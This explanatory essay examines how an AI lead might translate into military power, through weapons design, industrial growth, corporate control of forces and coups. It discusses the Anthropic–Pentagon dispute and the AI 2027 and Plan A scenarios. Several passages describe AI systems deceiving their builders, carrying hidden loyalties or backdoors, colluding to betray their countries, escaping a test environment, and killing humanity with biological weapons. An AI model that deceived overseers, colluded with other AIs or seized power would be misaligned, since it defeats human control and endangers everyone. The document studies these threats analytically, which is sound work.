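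For now, Mazarr sees little sign that either government expects a sudden defeat. American officials believe they are ahead, and Chinese experts mostly describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

Stokes wants US agencies to study possible responses to an unexpected Chinese breakthrough, from diplomacy to strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as quoted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French site Developpez.com. William Hartung, an arms analyst quoted by 华侨网, considers it extremely reckless to attack data centres over what China might or might not do with them. Data centres have already been attacked in a smaller war, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United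 Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

Factories are large targets, but they are hard to eliminate. Germany's output of combat aircraft almost tripled between 1942 and 1944 despite heavy Allied bombing, partly because its manufacturers spread the work over many smaller sites. Drone assembly is even easier to disperse, since it needs little more than workshops. The best targets are plants with few substitutes, such as those that refine magnet metals or make chips. A rapidly growing robot industry would probably depend on several such plants at first, because it would not have had time to build spares. It could build them as it grew, so an attacker would have a reason to strike early.

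### Which lead is easier to hide, and which to deter?

Design is much easier to hide than production. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but the images do not show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing missiles. A company can also make its model much better without adding a building. Rivals may learn of the improvement only when someone leaks it or the resulting weapon appears.

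A country that doubled its industry every year would have far more trouble hiding that growth. It would need new power stations, mines and ports, and traders would notice its purchases of copper and magnets. If it began with a quarter of its rival's industry, it would take about two years to catch up. In that time, the rival could negotiate, build up its own industry or issue a specific threat, such as a blockade if construction continued.

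A threat works best when each side can see whether the other has crossed the line, and new factories are much easier to see than new software. But a factory that makes robots for hospitals can later make them for the army, and no international rule forbids economic growth. Few governments would risk a nuclear war over robot factories that had not yet produced a weapon. Deterrence is weaker still against a manufacturing lead that already exists. Nobody can deter China from building the motor plants, battery plants and shipyards it already has.

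## Could a frontier AI company turn a better model into military power?

A frontier AI company has no army, and it operates on the territory of a state that can give it orders. It could still try to gain military power by building its own factories and weapons, buying or working with companies that already make weapons, supplying a state on terms that give it a say in how the state fights, or gaining control of forces the state already has. Building factories would take the longest, while taking over existing forces would need almost no manufacturing.

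### Building its own industry

Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world ends with Tom Davidson's calculation of whether a single company could do the same. The company would first gain a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to own more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. Forethought estimates the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy that much in time even if it spent $1 trillion a year.

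Its robots and factories would therefore have to reproduce. Davidson assumes, generously in his view, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. The number of doublings it needs, n, has to satisfy:

$1 trillion × 2ⁿ > $400 trillion

The company would need just over 8.6 doublings of its capital. Nine would produce $512 trillion, so it would have to double its capital every month. At one doubling a year, Davidson's own estimate for the period after AGI, it would need almost nine years.

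| Starting capital | Doublings needed | Time if capital doubles monthly | Every three months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 12.0 | 1 year | 3 years | 12 years |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 9 months | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 5 months | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |

The speed of doubling matters more than starting capital, since ten times the capital saves only a little over three doublings. But doubling every month is extremely demanding. Even if a new factory took just one month to build, it would have to produce almost 17 times its cost every year, whereas American manufacturing today averages about half its cost.

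Davidson has since added a note saying that the analysis should start from the AI a company has just after AI has automated AI research and rapidly improved its own software, not from AGI. Such an AI would be far better at engineering than the first AGI, so he now finds it more plausible that factories could double fast enough. The correction is fair, but the company would still have to start with the motors, machine tools and robots that exist at the time.

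A company could become militarily dangerous long before it was larger than the rest of the world's economy. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled in size every year, it would match the capital of all American manufacturing in 2.4 years. In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson imagines the company making deals for special economic zones in places such as Texas, Canada and Siberia. He also thinks it would probably have to build an army in secret, because the existing military could otherwise stop it. But it is hard to see how a company could hide an industry that large.

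No AI company is close to affording this. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. At that rate, it would take almost 15 years to bring in $1 trillion, and Anthropic's operations lost money that quarter. The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which is close to Davidson's starting sum, but most of that will pay for computing and infrastructure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is richer and planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, but much of that was for data centres, which can help design robots but can't build them.

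Today's finances would matter less if a company did get a monopoly. Davidson points out that workers receive about half of the world's output as wages. If only one company sold AI able to replace them, it could collect part of that money. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so even 3% of it would bring in over $3 trillion. If several companies sold similar models, however, customers could switch to a cheaper one.

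### Buying or working with manufacturers

A company could save years by using existing factories, and some weapons makers would be cheap for an AI company to buy. Anthropic's revenue over about four hours equals SpektreWorks's entire $30 million contract for the LUCAS drone. But buying a drone designer would not secure a supply of motors, magnets and batteries.

An AI company can also work with a manufacturer without buying it. In December 2024 OpenAI and the American weapons maker Anduril announced that they would work together on defences against drones. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the French AI company Mistral has been building defence models. In arrangements like these, the state normally gets the weapons and the AI company gets money and experience.

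A state can also break up such a partnership by pressuring the manufacturer. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude models, it restricted contractors' use of them on Pentagon work as well as the military's own use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A federal judge blocked that order, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But even the narrower rule gives a manufacturer that depends on Pentagon orders a strong reason to choose a different AI partner.

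Owning the factory would not let the company make weapons freely either. US law classes bombs, and missiles with an explosive charge of more than a quarter of an ounce, as "destructive devices", which a company may make only with federal approval. An armed FPV drone carries far more explosive than that. A company could legally stockpile unarmed drones, but it would need a secret supply of warheads to use them as weapons.

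### Supplying a state

A company that supplies an army with AI can have more lasting influence than one that supplies shells. Each new version of the model behaves as the company trained it to, and an army that refuses new versions soon falls behind. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how much influence this gives a company that has competitors.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military was using Claude in classified systems, including the Maven targeting system. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on the court's opinion, Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's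 chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and within a week Hegseth had formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights. The Pentagon feared that a supplier with such limits might disable its software during an operation. It feared this partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

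In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that it still shaped Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority considered it irrelevant whether Anthropic's intentions were good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against sabotage and deception, not against a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and being labelled a threat.

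| Date in 2026 | Who refused whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses | The Pentagon excluded Claude in March |
| 12 June | The US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models | Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until July |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco struck down a second risk label | The first label stayed, because it rested on a different law |
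| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington refused to remove the first label | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms because it had other suppliers. In March it gave its offices 180 days, until early September, to remove Claude. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whom Vincent (2026) quotes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that soldiers using Maven much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference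 to features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is not a fair test of the replacement models.

Anthropic could refuse because it didn't need the contract, which was worth about 1% of one quarter's revenue. The label hurt the company more. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result.

In June, President Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also bring in models from several suppliers and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year where they need a company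 for national security, which would matter most for a company whose AI nobody else could match.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the US National Security Agency, describes the government as dependent on a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. In the same article, Michael Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing access to the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. How much the government loses depends on how far ahead the company is. If rivals are a few months behind, the government loses little by switching to one of them. If the company had the only superintelligence, it could demand far more, but the government would also have far more reason to take control of it.

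Threatening to move abroad would probably not help the company. The June order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the government's reasons but complied. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had worked with regulators and added a new filter to block attempts to exploit the models.

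European companies would be in a different legal position, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. As Constantin points out, a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to.

### Gaining control of existing forces

A group that took over a state's forces would get weapons the state had already built. Davidson calls one version of this an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a few people use AI to seize power illegitimately. In past coups, leaders needed some soldiers to take part and senior officers not to resist. Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could fully replace soldiers and officials, because a leader would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

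One danger is a *hidden loyalty*. An AI system might appear to serve the government while secretly serving one person, such as the head of the company that trained it. If the military used that AI to design its later systems, the loyalty could spread to them, and human engineers might not be able to find it. Researchers have already made simple models that behave normally until they encounter a particular cue. Davidson does not find these models frightening, because a coup would require an AI that could judge when to act, as a human spy does.

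A second danger is *exclusive access*, where a small group has much more capable AI than anyone else and uses it to work out how to gain power. This could be a threat even before the armed forces adopt the AI. It requires a large gap between the leading project and the rest. Davidson thinks such a gap could open because spending on AI development roughly triples each year, so fewer companies will be able to afford it. He also thinks a lead of a few months could become much larger once AI does the research, and that a government might merge several companies' projects into one.

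Heads of state may be a bigger danger than companies, because a president could openly demand that military AI obey the president personally. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at roughly 10% over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% for a coup without AI. These are guesses, and they include coups by heads of state as well as by companies.

Armed forces in late 2026 are not automated enough for this kind of coup. Even Ukraine's drones depend on crews and support staff who could refuse to take part. Having several AI suppliers also makes a loyalty harder to hide, because a rival with equally good AI might detect it. Even a successful coup in one country would fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage as long as other countries had nuclear weapons.

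Davidson proposes several safeguards for the time when armies are more automated:

- Military AI should follow the law, and different commanders should control different groups of robots.
- Companies should secure the training process so that nobody, including the chief executive, can secretly change whom a model serves.
- Nobody should have access to a powerful model with all its restrictions removed.
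- Outside evaluators and government security teams should have access to AI as capable as the company's own.

In Gultasli's 2026 interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson says the main measure he firmly supports is greater transparency, because outsiders cannot currently tell how companies train and test their models. He accepts that a powerful chief executive or president could try to remove these safeguards, but he hopes that boards, colleagues, legislators and judges would resist if they had agreed on the rules beforehand.

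Protecting the state from a company can also make it easier for a president to misuse the state's AI. If a company cannot disable or restrict its model, it cannot use the model to pressure the army, but it also cannot stop the model from carrying out an illegal order. A human soldier has a duty to refuse such an order, but an AI trained for complete obedience would carry it out. Trump's memorandum requires lawful use and holds commanders responsible, but Nguyen notes that it does not settle who sets the limits. Nguyen wants Congress to set them.

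### How fast could others stop a company?

Governments have strong legal powers over companies, but some of those powers work slowly. The United States sued Google over its monopoly in internet search in October 2020 and did not win until August 2024, when the court had yet to decide on a remedy. Davidson expects a company with a monopoly on AI to fight antitrust action in court and lobby against it, while trying to make the government too dependent on the company to intervene. The Anthropic case went faster, but almost seven months still passed between Hegseth's decision and the appeals court's ruling. In just six months, a company that doubled its factories every month would have 64 times as many.

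Executive orders can take effect much sooner, as the export controls did in June. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. Seizing a company is harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A government that believed a company was preparing a coup would probably act without waiting for a court ruling.

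Employees could also stop a company by leaking its plans or refusing to work on them. They have the most power while the company still needs them to improve its models. Once AI does most of the research, managers can assign people to other work and limit the most sensitive projects to a small group. Davidson's safeguards would therefore have to be in place before then.

The company would depend on its suppliers for longer. Davidson told Gultasli that TSMC in Taiwan accounts for roughly half of the world's advanced AI computing capacity and that no other firm comes close to matching ASML's chipmaking machines. Either could refuse to help the company expand. But chips already in a data centre keep working, so the company could go on improving its software for months after deliveries stopped. Cutting off the electricity would stop that work at once, unless the company had its own generators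 and enough fuel.

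## How do AGI scenarios get from an AI lead to armed force?

General arguments about AI and war often leave open who builds the weapons, where, and how soon. A scenario with dates has to fill in these details, which makes its assumptions easier to test. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By October 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that is better at AI research than any human, and some of its staff suspect that the AI is working against them. The story then splits into two endings, one in which a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the AI and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

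### The race ending

In late 2026 the Pentagon gives OpenBrain more contracts for hacking, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy delays the work. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. The president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. By August, American officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI would leave an opponent defenceless, though DeepCent is only two months behind.

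In one scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. By the middle of 2028 it has convinced the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and it promises a way to counter them within months. The generals drop their objections to letting machines act without human approval, and Chinese AIs persuade Beijing in the same way. Both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. At first, people build the factories, following the AI's instructions through phones and smart glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy doubles in about a year, or faster while it can still buy what it needs from ordinary firms.

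The weapons that matter most need far less industrial capacity. In its notes, *AI 2027* proposes a fleet of undersea drones that would follow every enemy missile submarine and attack them all at once. A few thousand drones might be enough. It also proposes self-guided drones small enough for spies to smuggle in large numbers to within a few kilometres of a base. Its other ideas are software for intelligence analysis, command and espionage. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view that weapons design could decide a war before robot factories have grown large.

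Nobody tests these weapons in a war. In 2029 the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves only the AIs, and a jointly designed successor replaces them both. In mid-2030 the successor releases a dozen biological weapons, which kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors. It could not safely have done this in 2027, when people still had the nuclear weapons and most of the physical power. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, adds that a hostile AI would first need its own industrial base, so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out". The attack in this ending therefore depends on weapons design for its method and on production for its timing.

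### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain loses its lead because it shuts down the suspect AI and builds one whose reasoning people can read. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 it has a model that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The president decides to race for superiority over China instead of seeking a deal.

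In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain starts by buying car plants. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so they estimate that 10% of its car plants might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, and selling half a percent of its shares would raise $50 billion. It expects to make a million robots a month by mid-2028, counting vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoids. The Pentagon gets first choice of the robots, but the robot army is still much smaller than human armies.

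In July the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The American AI gets most of those resources because its side is stronger. Two years later the AIs organise a bloodless coup in China with the help of drones. America's advantage in this ending comes from having more chips, which are also manufactured goods. Its lead in producing chips gives it a lead in AI, and its AI then makes the winning deal.

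### Where a million robots a month would come from

The slowdown ending reaches a million robots a month about six months sooner than the race ending. A one-year doubling time is too slow to explain either ending, because production would take 3.3 years to grow from 100,000 robots a month to a million. In 2028 the scenario depends much more on how quickly AI can convert existing factories than on that doubling time.

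Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that conversion would be about five times as fast as in the Second World War, which they call a reasonable guess. Alexander compares it with Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, which took three years to reach full output. At five times that speed, it would have taken about seven months. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the team's estimate as one year and says he is sceptical even of that, although he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his co-authors' research.

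An AI that watched every worker and called every supplier would prevent many delays, but it would still have to wait for new machine tools, as Ford did. Robots and electric cars both use motors, batteries and power electronics, so they have more in common than bombers and cars did in 1941. The hardest robot parts to get are the precise gearboxes in the joints. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that gearbox supply limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, though it projects that the limit will rise. A million humanoids a month would be 24 times that rate. The shortage would matter less if most of the million were vehicles or simpler machines.

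Governments are also expected to remove barriers to automation in these scenarios, because a country that automates fully might grow by 50% a year and a hesitant one by only 25%. Astral Codex Ten calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide". At those rates, a year's delay would be costly but hardly suicidal, since the faster country gains 20% on the slower one each year and would need almost four years to double its relative size.

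The evidence for a one-year doubling time is fairly thin too. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. However, the calculation leaves out the steelworks, battery plants and chip plants that supply Tesla. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* considers a whole economy and estimates that, if automated, it could double in four to eight months with the fastest-growing mix of existing production methods. One year is therefore not obviously too optimistic once robots can do all the work.

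A one-year doubling time is too slow to produce the end of the race scenario. If the zones start 2029 at a million robots a month and double their output over the year, they build about 17 million robots that year, or one for every seven factory workers in China. Yet in the scenario, the robot economy has filled all the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, so growth must speed up enormously during 2029. AI 2027, like Davidson and Hadshar, treats a doubling time of weeks as eventually possible, but only with machines that nobody yet knows how to build.

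### Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario that recommends what governments should do rather than forecasting what they will do. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that each country would move its AI chips to data centres that the other can inspect. The planners think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

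Plan A covers production as well as AI. It warns that even a modest difference in growth could end in conquest. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. Under the plan, the two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to zones that both can monitor. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, each nation limits itself to one doubling a year, which would still be extraordinarily fast. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or doubles about every 16 months.

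Equal growth rates would also keep China's manufacturing output at about twice America's, even after ten doublings had increased both a thousandfold. The American negotiators would have to accept that gap or ask for a higher limit for their own country.

If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the computing capacity the other had added since signing. So that this wouldn't require bombing anyone's homeland, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. This arrangement addresses an objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that a broken deal would start a much faster and more dangerous race than there would have been without one. Forethought thinks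 this matters little if disaster was almost certain anyway, but matters a lot if the original risk was only about 10%. After the data centres were destroyed, both countries would still have all the factories they had built in the meantime, so a renewed contest would depend more on production than the original one did.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes both governments have abilities that only one of them has. In Friedman's view, China is good at directing firms, allocating land and power, and mobilising industry, but bad at independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions and capital markets but cannot direct companies and construction as quickly. The point about the United States also applies to *AI 2027*, where America converts car plants to robot production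 within months. The Pentagon's slow drone deliveries in 2026 suggest that such a fast conversion would be difficult.

Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something similar at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

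### If AI stops improving

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European research organisation, has published five scenarios that differ in how far AI advances. In the Plateau scenario of its *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI never becomes generally intelligent. Models run short of training data by 2026 and still fail at basic reasoning, American investment stalls, and Europe builds on freely available models. By 2027 the main progress is in smaller, cheaper models that run on local computers.

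The Plateau's summary does not model the production of robots or weapons, but its implications for military power are fairly clear. Without superhuman engineers or general-purpose robots, AI would improve targeting and guidance software, and countries would fight with roughly the factories they have now. This would favour China in any long war in which numbers mattered. But in 2026, contrary to CFG's scenario, AI kept improving and American investment did not stall.

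### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Who leads | From superhuman AI to mass production | Deciding weapon | Rival's response | Design or production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The US, by two to three months | About 12 months, to a million robots a month | Biological weapons, used by the AI against everyone | China builds its own zones and weapons | Design, once the AI has its own industry |
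| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The US, with five times China's computing power | About 4 months, to a planned million a month | A deal between AIs, then a coup | China builds zones, then signs a treaty | Better AI, thanks to more chips |
| Plan A | Neither side, by agreement | Treaty limits replace the race | None in use; each side can destroy the other's new data centres | China accepts inspections | Neither, while the limits hold |
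| CFG, the Plateau | Nobody has superhuman AI | Not modelled | Not modelled | Europe builds on open models | Not modelled |

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on an AI betraying the country that built it. If the Chinese AI were loyal in the slowdown ending, there would be no coup, and China would still have its factories and nuclear weapons. Plan A works only if both governments sign and inspectors can detect cheating. The Plateau follows from assuming that AI research runs into a limit.

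### Changing the doubling time

Suppose both countries' AIs stay loyal and the arms race leads to a long conventional war. China starts with twice as much industry as the United States. The United States automates first, and China's industry does not grow until it automates too. From then on, both grow equally fast. The table shows how their industries compare once China has automated.

| American head start | Industry doubles every year | Industry doubles every four years |
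|---|---|---|
| 3 months | China's is 1.7 times as large | China's is 1.9 times as large |
| 1 year | Equal | China's is 1.7 times as large |
| 2 years | America's is twice as large | China's is 1.4 times as large |

If America has a two-year head start, the winner could depend on whether industry doubles every year or every four years. If it doubles every year, America can build twice as many weapons as China and doesn't need better designs. If it doubles every four years, China can still build 1.4 times as many weapons as America, and under Lanchester's square law American weapons would have to be about twice as lethal to compensate. In that case, China would probably win if it copied the American designs before the war ended.

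The lead in *AI 2027* is only two to three months, which is too short for America to overcome China's larger industry through faster growth. In a contest this close, better weapons matter more than fast-growing factories. America's weapons would need to be about 2.8 times as lethal as China's if industry doubled every year, and 3.7 times if it doubled every four years. Both figures are well below the Me 262 jet's 9 to 1, so a modest advantage in design could be enough while it lasted.

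In the race ending, slower growth would mainly help people against the AI. Suppose the AI needs a robot economy ten times as large as the one at the end of 2028 before it can do without human workers. The economy would reach that size in early 2032 if it doubled every year, but not until 2042 if each doubling took four years. People would have ten more years to discover the AI's deception while they could still shut it down.

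### How the forecasts have held up

The authors have revised their dates several times. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for an AI that can outperform the best human programmers by a year and a half. In a note added to *AI 2027* that November, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. By mid-2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, about 16 months later than in the story. If everything else moved by the same amount, the zones would reach a million robots a month in the spring of 2030.

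Several of the forecasts for 2026 can now be compared with events.

| Forecast in *AI 2027* | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading AI company earns $35 billion in 2026 | Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | Epoch AI estimated the American lead at a matter of months |
| The Pentagon slowly expands its work with the leading company in late 2026 | The military was already using Claude for targeting, and the Pentagon excluded it in March |
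| In January 2027 a model may be able to break into servers and evade detection | An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked another company |
| Tesla and others have built large fleets of robots by 2027 | Tesla had only just started its production line |

The forecasts about AI were roughly right or too cautious. Astral Codex Ten also credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, though Alexander helped write the scenario. The political forecast was less accurate. OpenBrain and the government grow steadily closer in the story, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic ended up in court.

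The scenario looks most optimistic about robotics. If shipments of humanoid robots kept growing about fivefold a year, as they did up to mid-2026, production would reach a million a month in the second half of 2029, provided suppliers could make enough gearboxes. Superhuman AI may therefore arrive when there are fewer robots and robot factories than in the scenario. Its first military uses would then have to need little new hardware, such as hacking, planning and better software for existing weapons.
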